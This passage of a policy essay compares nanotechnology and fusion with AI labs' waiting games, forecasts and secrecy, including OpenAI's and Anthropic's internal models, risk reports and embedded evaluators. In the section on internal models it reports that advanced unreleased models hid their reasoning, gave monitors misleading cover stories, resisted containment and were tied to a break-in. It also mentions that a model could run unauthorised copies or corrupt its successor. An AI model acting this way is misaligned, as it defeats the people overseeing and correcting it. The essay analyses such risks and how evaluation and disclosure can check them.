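Waiting games can also end or fail to start. *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games* finds that food-packaging companies were reluctant to take up nanotechnology despite its expected benefits, but that several waves of initiatives gradually produced a patchwork of rules and practices. In medicine, according to *A game with rules in the making*, legislators and regulators had so far avoided a very likely waiting game by giving up their usual wait-and-see approach and spreading the work of regulation more widely. A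 powerful customer, such as a government, could also end or prevent a waiting game by promising to buy a product, because its suppliers would no longer have to guess whether the others would take part.

### Which AI risks this suggests labs will study

AI labs could be in a waiting game over safety, though not over capabilities, where they think coming second would be very damaging. A lab may agree that the industry needs a demanding test or safeguard but put off paying for it until a regulator says what will count, while the regulator waits for the labs' data. The Environmental Protection Agency's experience suggests that voluntary requests will not produce much of that data, particularly about hazards.

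Nanotechnology also suggests that people find it easier to study a danger when the remedy lets the work continue. Scientists could accept research on toxic particles because the likely remedies were masks, coatings and shorter fibres. If grey goo had been a serious possibility, the remedy might have been to stop, as Joy proposed. This pattern only partly holds in AI labs. They do a great deal of work on dangers that they can manage with a filter or restricted access, such as a user asking for help with a biological weapon. But some also study whether their models could escape human control, a problem that might have no such convenient remedy.

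The biggest difference is that AI labs publicise the kind of catastrophe that nanotechnology's leaders denied. Some of the labs' founders worried about it before they had anything to sell. Roco and Smalley could call assemblers impossible without risking their funding, because the government was paying them for particles and coatings. An AI lab can't easily call its catastrophe impossible, because the system that might escape control is the same one it tells investors it will build to cure diseases.

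Nanotechnology's leaders were raising billions of dollars, and they judged that talk of catastrophe would hurt their funding. This counts against any general rule that such talk brings in money, as some critics say it does for AI labs. But nanotechnology's leaders were asking politicians who had to answer to voters, while the labs depend mostly on investors and customers, who may be less easily alarmed.

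A lab that admits to a danger also faces awkward questions about its efforts to prevent it. Nobody expected the National Nanotechnology Initiative to publish a budget for stopping runaway replicators. But Anthropic has said AI could be catastrophic, so outsiders can reasonably ask how much of its computing power goes to safety.

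## Fusion: secrecy, and what happens when the promised date passes

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and physicists have hoped to generate electricity with it since the 1950s. They have repeatedly predicted roughly when they would succeed, and many of those dates have passed. Fusion is therefore a better guide to what a field does when it is late than the genome project, which finished early, or nanotechnology, whose grandest promises never had firm dates.

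A fusion machine has to heat its fuel to many millions of degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. It also has to keep the plasma away from the walls, usually with magnets. In the 1950s nobody knew how hard this would be.

### The secret programmes

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set up secret fusion programmes around 1951. Fusion releases neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs. According to the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *History*, this was why the American work remained classified. Some US officials feared that small countries could use a fusion machine to make bombs without building costly reactors, a fear that Austin calls "almost paranoid".

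Fusion programmes also responded to rumours of a rival's success. In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a physicist working for him had achieved a controlled release of atomic energy at millions of degrees. The claim was false, but it stimulated the American and Soviet programmes, according to *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008), a history from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

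Secrecy hid how much the three countries were duplicating one another's work. All of them were trying to squeeze plasma with magnetic fields, and all found that it became unstable and broke up. American and Soviet researchers had separately mistaken neutrons from their machines for a sign of fusion, when the plasma was too cold for it. Igor Kurchatov, the founder of the Soviet programme, described this mistake in a surprisingly open lecture in April 1956 at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research laboratory.

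### ZETA

The following year Harwell made the mistake itself. Its new ring-shaped machine, ZETA, was the largest fusion device in the world. On August 30, 1957, it began producing about a million neutrons per pulse. The team estimated that the plasma had reached as much as five million degrees, which would account for roughly that many neutrons.

In November a minister told Parliament that the neutrons probably came from fusion but "may possibly be due to other complex nuclear processes" (Hansard, 1957). By then the story had leaked, and the British press was running about two articles a week on ZETA. Britain and the United States had agreed to publish their results together, but the head of the American programme delayed publication while his scientists checked their own results. British newspapers accused the Americans of stalling because they were behind.

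On January 24, 1958, Harwell's director, the Nobel laureate John Cockcroft, spoke to 400 journalists. ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* (2018) recounts how he began by cautioning that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from. After repeated questions, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. The next day's headlines announced unlimited fuel for millions of years.

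Lyman Spitzer, who founded the fusion programme at Princeton, calculated that ZETA could not have heated its plasma so quickly. The Soviet programme's leader, Lev Artsimovich, rejected the result as soon as he read the published paper. Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar as ZETA, ran the decisive test. Fusion in a hot plasma should send neutrons out evenly in all directions. Rose found that ZETA's neutrons favoured one direction, and that the pattern reversed when the team reversed the electric current. Instabilities were accelerating a few particles, which produced neutrons when they hit others. Harwell withdrew the claim on May 16.

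While Rose was making his measurements, politicians were still celebrating. In a debate on March 20, recorded in Hansard (1958), one MP attacked the government for keeping quiet about "this magnificent achievement", and another asked it to pay more attention to the propaganda value of such discoveries.

ITER, the international fusion project under construction in France, draws the lesson that fusion research was doomed if countries pursued it in secret. Outsiders did find the error quickly once they could read the results. But Kurchatov had already warned Harwell about false neutrons, and Cockcroft mentioned the problem in his own statement. Spitzer had visited ZETA before the announcement, and his group at first thought fusion was probable. Harwell also had nearly five months to borrow Rose's detector from across the hangar. Secrecy made the error harder to catch, but so did national rivalry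 and a press that wanted a victory. The leaks made things worse by publicizing the claim before most physicists could examine the data.

### Why the secrecy ended

In late 1957 an American fusion scientist, James Tuck, argued against publishing because the field looked so promising. Within a year the United States and Britain had declassified their programmes, just before a large United Nations conference in Geneva. One reason was that fusion no longer seemed close. A veteran of the American programme recalls in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* that by the late 1950s researchers recognised that the problem would be "long and difficult" and that everyone would benefit from sharing information. Officials also worried less about fusion neutrons being used to make plutonium, because countries could now make it in ordinary nuclear reactors, whose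 designs were becoming public.

Diplomacy also played a part. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, describes fusion as a useful way for the Cold War powers to cooperate. She quotes an Italian official who noticed at a conference in Geneva that the Soviet delegates were very open about fusion and very guarded about every other nuclear subject. He thought this was probably because fusion was still at a "university stage". The comparison gives his explanation some support because the delegates and the conference were the same, but the other subjects also had more military value, which could also explain the difference.

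Openness changed how scientists handled the next big claim. In 1968 Artsimovich reported that a Soviet machine called a tokamak, which holds plasma in a ring with strong magnets, had reached ten million degrees. Western physicists suspected an error like the one at ZETA. He invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature with lasers, a technique developed on ZETA after that error. They confirmed the result in 1969, and laboratories around the world began building tokamaks. The Soviet Union gained prestige by letting its Cold War rivals check its best result.

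### Dates that depended on money

At a UN conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 ZETA's chief scientist, Peter Thonemann, thought it would take ten years to find out whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to find out whether it was economic. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, did not expect fusion to be of practical importance in the twentieth century.

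Teller was right. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference, told the IAEA that journalists would not accept "we don't know" as an answer. Scientists said "20 years or more" because nobody could predict what would happen over such a long period. He thought giving numbers at all might have been a mistake.

The US government later tried to make its dates more rigorous. In ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the federal energy research agency gave five dates for a demonstration power plant, depending on how much Congress was willing to spend:

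| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Basic research at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never |
| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

The total cost would be roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. ERDA added that it could reach the same dates with less money, or earlier dates with the same money, by requiring fewer demonstrated results before each new step. For ERDA, the risk was that the programme would fail, but an AI lab that wants to finish sooner without more money faces a similar temptation.

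Congress chose a date close to the middle one. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". Congress found that a lack of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that funding would have to double within seven years. In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, the promise had become a requirement. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act, according to Dean (2002), who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan.

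By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, less than a third of ERDA's estimate in 1990 dollars. Officials had moved the date for the demonstration plant to about 2020, and later moved it to 2025. Then Congress lost patience. It cut the annual budget from $357.2 million to $244.1 million, according to AIP's *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee's Report on Restructured Program* (1996). The Department of Energy (1996) responded by turning a programme to develop a power source into one that concentrated on fusion science, a worthwhile goal that was also much easier to meet.

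Fusion scientists therefore have a fair excuse for missing the 1998 date, since Congress didn't provide the funding they had said they needed. But a forecast of "twenty years if you fund us" is very hard to disprove, because nobody can say what the money would have achieved. Projects that were funded offer a better test, and two of the largest were also late.

The National Ignition Facility in California cost about $3.5 billion and fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. Ignition means that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it. The facility's managers aimed to achieve this by the autumn of 2012 but succeeded ten years late.

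The other is ITER, a giant tokamak that the European Union and six other partners are building. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to cost about €5 billion and start in 2016. They later moved the start to 2019 and then to 2025, and the cost estimate rose to around €20 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting in 2034, which would add €5 billion to the cost, and waiting until 2039 to use the fuel mixture needed for large amounts of fusion power. The planned start was therefore ten years away in both 2006 and 2024, though under the latest plan the machine would be more complete when it started.

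Part of the delay came from a safety decision. In January 2022 France's nuclear regulator refused to let ITER proceed with an irreversible stage of assembly until it had answered questions about radiation shielding and badly fitting parts. ITER later took apart completed work to repair defects. ITER's partners were cooperating and had no product to sell, so they had less to lose by stopping than a company in a race would.

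### Is fusion always thirty years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested it by searching for publications that said how far off fusion was. They found 45 from the mid-1980s to 2022, recorded the number of years in each, and fitted curves separately for the first plant to supply a grid and for the first commercial plant. Adding their results for the first plant to the year of the estimate gives the date that scientists were expecting:

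| Year of estimate | Years away | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Between 1993 and 2013, the expected date for fusion moved back by more than 20 years, so the expected wait grew longer. The date has not changed since, as it should not if a forecast is sound.

The review shows that "always thirty" is wrong, but its evidence is weaker than the decimal places suggest and can't establish that 2041 is right. Takeda and his co-authors could not search systematically, and they counted people who were only repeating the joke, reasoning that a writer who quotes "30 years" probably shares the sentiment. A straight line fitted to the estimates shows no statistically significant trend, though the curves fit better. Some of the recent estimates are private companies' own targets, which may be optimistic because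 the companies need investors. Takeda is chief strategist of a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away* notes.

### Cold fusion

People had waited decades for fusion power, and a shortcut to it would have been worth a fortune. On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced one at a press conference at the University of Utah. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said that the cell gave off more heat than chemistry could explain and that the heat came from fusion at room temperature.

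Pons and Fleischmann had wanted about 18 more months to work on it. But they had learned that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was doing related experiments. Jones had reviewed their application for government funding, and they feared he would take the credit. The University of Utah feared losing the patents. The two groups agreed to send papers to *Nature* together on March 24. Utah held its press conference the day before. Pons and Fleischmann had sent a paper to another journal, but it had not yet appeared.

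A simple calculation showed that Pons and Fleischmann had reported far too few neutrons for fusion to explain the heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. A cell producing one watt of heat would need about 1.7 trillion fusions a second and would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone working beside it. Pons and Fleischmann reported tens of thousands a second. They had also not published the obvious comparison, the same experiment with ordinary water.

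Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the work, and some quickly announced success. Georgia Tech reported neutrons on April 10 but withdrew the claim within days, after discovering that its detector was responding to heat. Also in April, Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research. On May 1, Caltech researchers presented thorough negative results. Harwell, which had been misled by neutrons before, tried for three months to repeat the work with advice from Fleischmann and found nothing. In November, a Department of Energy panel concluded there was no convincing evidence of a useful energy source.

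The Utah researchers were competing for credit for the discovery, and the expected rewards were enormous, so the chemists and their university had reasons to announce before checking. But Jones made far more modest claims under the same pressure, so competition alone did not determine how careful people were. The correction took only weeks because anyone with palladium and heavy water could try the experiment, whereas few people could check a claim about an unreleased AI model.

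### Ignition and the private companies

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility finally achieved ignition. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, which released 3.15. The result was a scientific milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what came out. The facility exists mainly to help maintain nuclear weapons without testing them and was never a prototype power plant.

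Private companies have made much bolder promises. According to an industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, three out of four expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. Helion, in which Sam Altman invested $375 million in 2021, said that year that its next machine would produce electricity in 2024. The machine started running around the end of 2024. By February 2026 Helion had reported heating plasma to 150 million degrees, but had not reported any net electricity. It has also contracted to supply Microsoft with electricity from a power plant in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to finish its demonstration tokamak in 2025 and now expects to switch it on in 2027.

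These delays are short by fusion's standards. The companies have better magnets and computers than earlier researchers, and a contract with a customer is a firmer commitment than a goal in an act of Congress. But investors pay for progress towards a date. In 2014, Lockheed Martin promised a compact prototype within five years, and it later quietly dropped the project.

### Lighter rules for fusion

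In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to regulate fusion machines much as it regulates particle accelerators and radioactive materials in hospitals. Fusion companies will not need to go through the far more demanding licensing process for fission reactors, which split heavy atoms. Congress wrote the approach into law the following year, and Britain has also exempted fusion from the licences its fission plants need.

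The different hazards of fission and fusion explain much of this. A fission reactor holds a large stock of fuel, its chain reaction can run out of control, and the fuel stays dangerously hot after shutdown. A fusion plasma contains at most a few grams of fuel and goes out when something disturbs it. ERDA listed these advantages in 1976, long before private companies were asking for lighter rules, though ERDA was also promoting fusion. Fusion plants would still have to contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and dispose of parts that neutrons had made radioactive.

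The companies' promises probably explain the timing of the decision. Nobody had built a fusion power plant, but investors wanted to know how one would be regulated, and the industry campaigned for the lighter rules. The NRC's staff had recommended a hybrid system, with a way to put the more hazardous machines under stricter rules. The commissioners instead chose the lighter system for all the machines then expected, and told the staff to come back if a design seemed much more dangerous. The promises may have influenced that choice too.

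Fusion received roughly the same rules as accelerators, which suggests that hazard mattered more than the promise of clean energy. Had that promise earned fusion special treatment, its rules should have been lighter than those for equally hazardous machines with less to offer. The old worry about bombs remains, since a fusion plant's neutrons could still make plutonium, but a plant would have no ordinary reason to keep uranium near the machine, so inspectors would know to look for it there.

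AI labs could not easily make the same case for light regulation. Producing more electricity doesn't make a fusion plant capable of melting down, but an AI system that is better at research may also be better at breaking into computers.

### After the date has passed

American fusion research lost a third of its budget in 1996 because of missed dates, but it continued. Its supporters blamed a lack of money, with some justification, and the government redefined the goal. Later, a new group of companies set new dates and had no responsibility for the old ones. The original promise survived because it was so valuable and nobody showed that it was impossible.

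AI labs have also been changing their goals. OpenAI's president, for example, called AGI a "mission concept". But he said this as OpenAI released a model that he thought might have reached AGI, whereas fusion's managers changed their goal because they were falling short of it. AI has also recently progressed faster than many forecasts, while fusion has mostly been slower, so the joke that fusion is always thirty years away is no reason to expect AGI to be late.

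Whether a forecast is too early or too late matters for safety. Each delay in fusion gave regulators more time, and the NRC could choose its rules before there were any fusion power plants to license. A lab that schedules its safeguards around a forecast has no such extra time if the dangerous capability arrives earlier than predicted.

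## How the expectation of AGI is used to justify secrecy

Governments opened up fusion research in the late 1950s partly because success no longer seemed close. AI labs have moved in the opposite direction, from publishing much of their research when AGI seemed distant to becoming more secretive as they have come to expect it soon.

A lab might withhold information to prevent misuse, to deny rivals an advantage, or to protect its own reputation or legal position. Companies often mix these reasons, but each one calls for keeping different things from different people:

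| Reason | What to withhold | From whom | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ways around safeguards, unfixed security flaws | Anyone who might use them to do harm | Vetted testers and governments |
| Denying rivals an advantage | Training methods, research plans, details of computing power | Competing developers | Evaluators and regulators who promise confidentiality |
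| Protecting reputation or legal position | Lawyers' advice, personal details of staff and users | The press, the public, opponents in court | Courts and regulators with a legal right to ask |

Outsiders can test an act of secrecy against the reason a lab gives for it. If a lab says it fears criminals but also turns away vetted testers, fear of misuse can't be the whole explanation. Competition may be a good reason to hide how a lab trained a model, but it is a poor reason to hide that the model deceived its testers, because knowing this rarely helps anyone build a better model.

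Expecting AGI soon makes a leaked method seem more dangerous and a lead over rivals more valuable. But it doesn't make a lab any more justified in hiding its mistakes, because those mistakes matter more to everyone else if the technology is about to become extremely powerful.

### From the 2016 email to GPT-4

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, on January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article that questioned whether AI should be open. The article considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. In that scenario, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start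 being less open". He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that there was no need to share the science. Musk replied that he agreed.

OpenAI had no product to protect and no dangerous model at the time, so Sutskever's email is good evidence that expecting AGI can by itself lead to secrecy. But he also wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment, as VentureBeat reported. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. One email can't establish that about a whole company, but it does show that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, already expected the openness to be temporary while the company was using it to attract staff.

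OpenAI (2024) released the email in March 2024 to rebut the claim in Musk's lawsuit that the company had betrayed its mission. The main text of OpenAI's post quotes the email only as far as "not share the science" and stops just before the clause about recruitment, which appears only in the full copy further down the page.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made public Sutskever's forecast that it would share less of its research. It cited safety and security concerns as the reason, but not competitors. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

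In February 2019 OpenAI put the idea into practice with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper on the model but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It let selected researchers study the larger versions, released them in stages, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing power.

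OpenAI's conduct during the staged release fits its stated reason well, although some researchers accused it of seeking publicity and the release did attract attention. The company withheld what people could misuse, gave some outsiders access, and released it when the evidence changed. The copy also shows that this kind of secrecy doesn't last long once the method is public.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It did publish a long account of the model's dangers, as the Charter had led people to expect. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, because it made no sense to open-source something as powerful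 as AGI would be.

Competition explains why OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 better than concern about misuse does. The number of chips OpenAI used could have been useful to a rival that already had plenty, but a criminal who learned it would still have had to buy the chips. A company with a product as valuable as GPT-4 would probably have kept its methods secret even if it had expected AGI in 2060. The expectation of AGI gave OpenAI a way to defend ordinary commercial secrecy as good for the public.

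OpenAI has also considered openness as a way to hinder competitors, so a lab's decision to publish doesn't prove that it is acting in the public interest. In an October 2022 email to the board, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or another company did, partly because it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

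### What staff may say

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the safety researchers who left that year, refused even though he thought the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then obtained company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise. Anthropic, which had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, said that summer that it was removing them.

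Only the desire to protect OpenAI's reputation or legal position can explain these terms. Employees had already promised to keep trade secrets, so a ban on criticism did nothing more to keep training methods from rivals or dangerous techniques from criminals. It could, however, stop former employees from criticising OpenAI based on publicly reported facts.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop forbidding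 criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after these channels failed. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

California has since adopted part of this. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has protected some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they have to report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. This provision doesn't protect an engineer who works on ordinary products or a safety researcher who goes straight to a journalist.

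People still go to journalists despite the secrecy. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic over models the public had never seen.

### Models that stay inside the company

According to those sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. In tests, researchers have found the models hard to contain, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop.

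A secret model can have visible results, unlike a secret training method. If an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, outsiders would know that Anthropic had something remarkable but couldn't try it.

Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep such a model from the public, since criminals can't use a model they can't access. The company also gives up sales by withholding it. But internal use is dangerous too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model with the wrong goals could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt its successor, long before anyone considers a public release. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company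 had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Keeping a model internal also helps a lab compete, since its own researchers can use the best available AI while its rivals cannot. If the model is good at AI research, this advantage could be worth more than the lost sales. So outsiders can't tell from a decision not to release a model whether the lab is being careful or trying to get ahead. They can learn more from whether the lab also limits what its own staff and AI agents do with the model, and whether it lets outsiders check.

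The rules on internal use of models are weak. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework Anthropic uses alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on it. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility. That may be true, but without binding provisions, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment about the models they know least about.

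### Redacted risk reports

Labs now publish some information about internal models in risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased system, called only "Model 2", that was the company's most capable model in mid-July. Anthropic has also shown a fuller private version of the report to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

METR's reviews show how much can depend on material the public doesn't see. When METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI that automates research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Much of that evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any important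 field.

METR came to a similar conclusion about the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

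The public report left out examples that pointed to weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, so people who read only that report would have been too confident in the monitoring. The examples might have helped someone evade it, which would be a legitimate reason to withhold them. But Anthropic could still have disclosed publicly that they existed and pointed to weaknesses. Readers eventually learned this from METR, because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and did neither.

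A second difference between the public and private versions is harder to defend. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

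Rivals could have done little with that extra precision, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving it out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer the lower-sounding description, though nobody has shown that it chose the description for that reason.

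Anthropic's other disclosures make deliberate concealment less likely. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that the company revealed it had once run AI agents without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. A company concerned only with its reputation would have left that out.

### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab that can't publish its evidence can show it to somebody the public trusts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so the company would give evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October. Under the new terms, they can publish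 without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still make them redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

The first large study from inside the company appeared on November 5. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast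 as before, but that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's conduct mostly fits that reason, because it let METR see the evidence, publish its main conclusions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't check which is right. By comparison, physicists outside Harwell could show what was wrong with the ZETA fusion result only because they could read it.

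OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some respects. The four organisations in its November pilot are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

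The restriction on employees' statements protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also makes it harder for evaluators to report a problem that staff know about but that does not appear in the data. The *Right to Warn* signatories feared that the public would never hear about this kind of problem.

Some critics think the evaluators are too close to the labs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

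These are real weaknesses, particularly the lack of authority. But METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. Anthropic had no interest in publicizing either point. So METR seems independent enough to report bad news, at least while Anthropic gives it access.

### Does secrecy buy safety?

The best argument for secrecy is that if a careful lab hides its methods, its rivals will take longer to catch up, and the lab can use its lead to make its models safer before anyone else builds something equally powerful. Publishing everything would give the methods to developers who would take fewer precautions.

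Secrecy slows some rivals, although staff change jobs and labs often discover similar methods separately. The argument for secrecy is weaker when it assumes that a lab will use its lead to improve safety. A lab that is six months ahead could use those months for safety work or to get further ahead. Secrecy improves safety only in the first case, and outsiders need to see inside the lab to know which it is doing. That is a strong reason to let evaluators see whatever a lab hides from its rivals.

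Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that a lab's models are safe. A lab with safe models always announces that they are safe. A lab with unsafe models makes the same announcement 80% of the time, usually because it hasn't noticed the problem. Hearing the announcement should raise your confidence only slightly, to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 74\%$$

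If an evaluator who would catch half of these mistakes agrees that the models are safe, your confidence should rise to 85%. If the evaluator would catch only one mistake in ten, it should rise to 76%. Evaluators therefore need enough access and time to find problems, and permission to publish them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that without access, resources and influence over real decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

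Labs can also publish more about what their models do without revealing how they built them. It would be reckless to release dangerous training methods daily, as the genome project's Bermuda rules required laboratories to do with their data. But a lab could promptly report safety incidents, failed tests and its rate of progress. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November by releasing data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had changed over time. It is less clear whether such openness would make the race less dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger generally grows as teams learn more about capabilities, but in a later model where luck affects who wins, openness usually makes the race safer.

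The remaining disputes concern information that really would help both rivals and the public, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November study. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. More than three years later, Anthropic still decides for itself which evidence would help its competitors too much.

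## What happens to safety commitments when a rival may be ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a safety promise when a lab expects less careful rivals to catch up. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026 to prepare for a situation that, by its own account, had not happened yet.

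### The promise to pause

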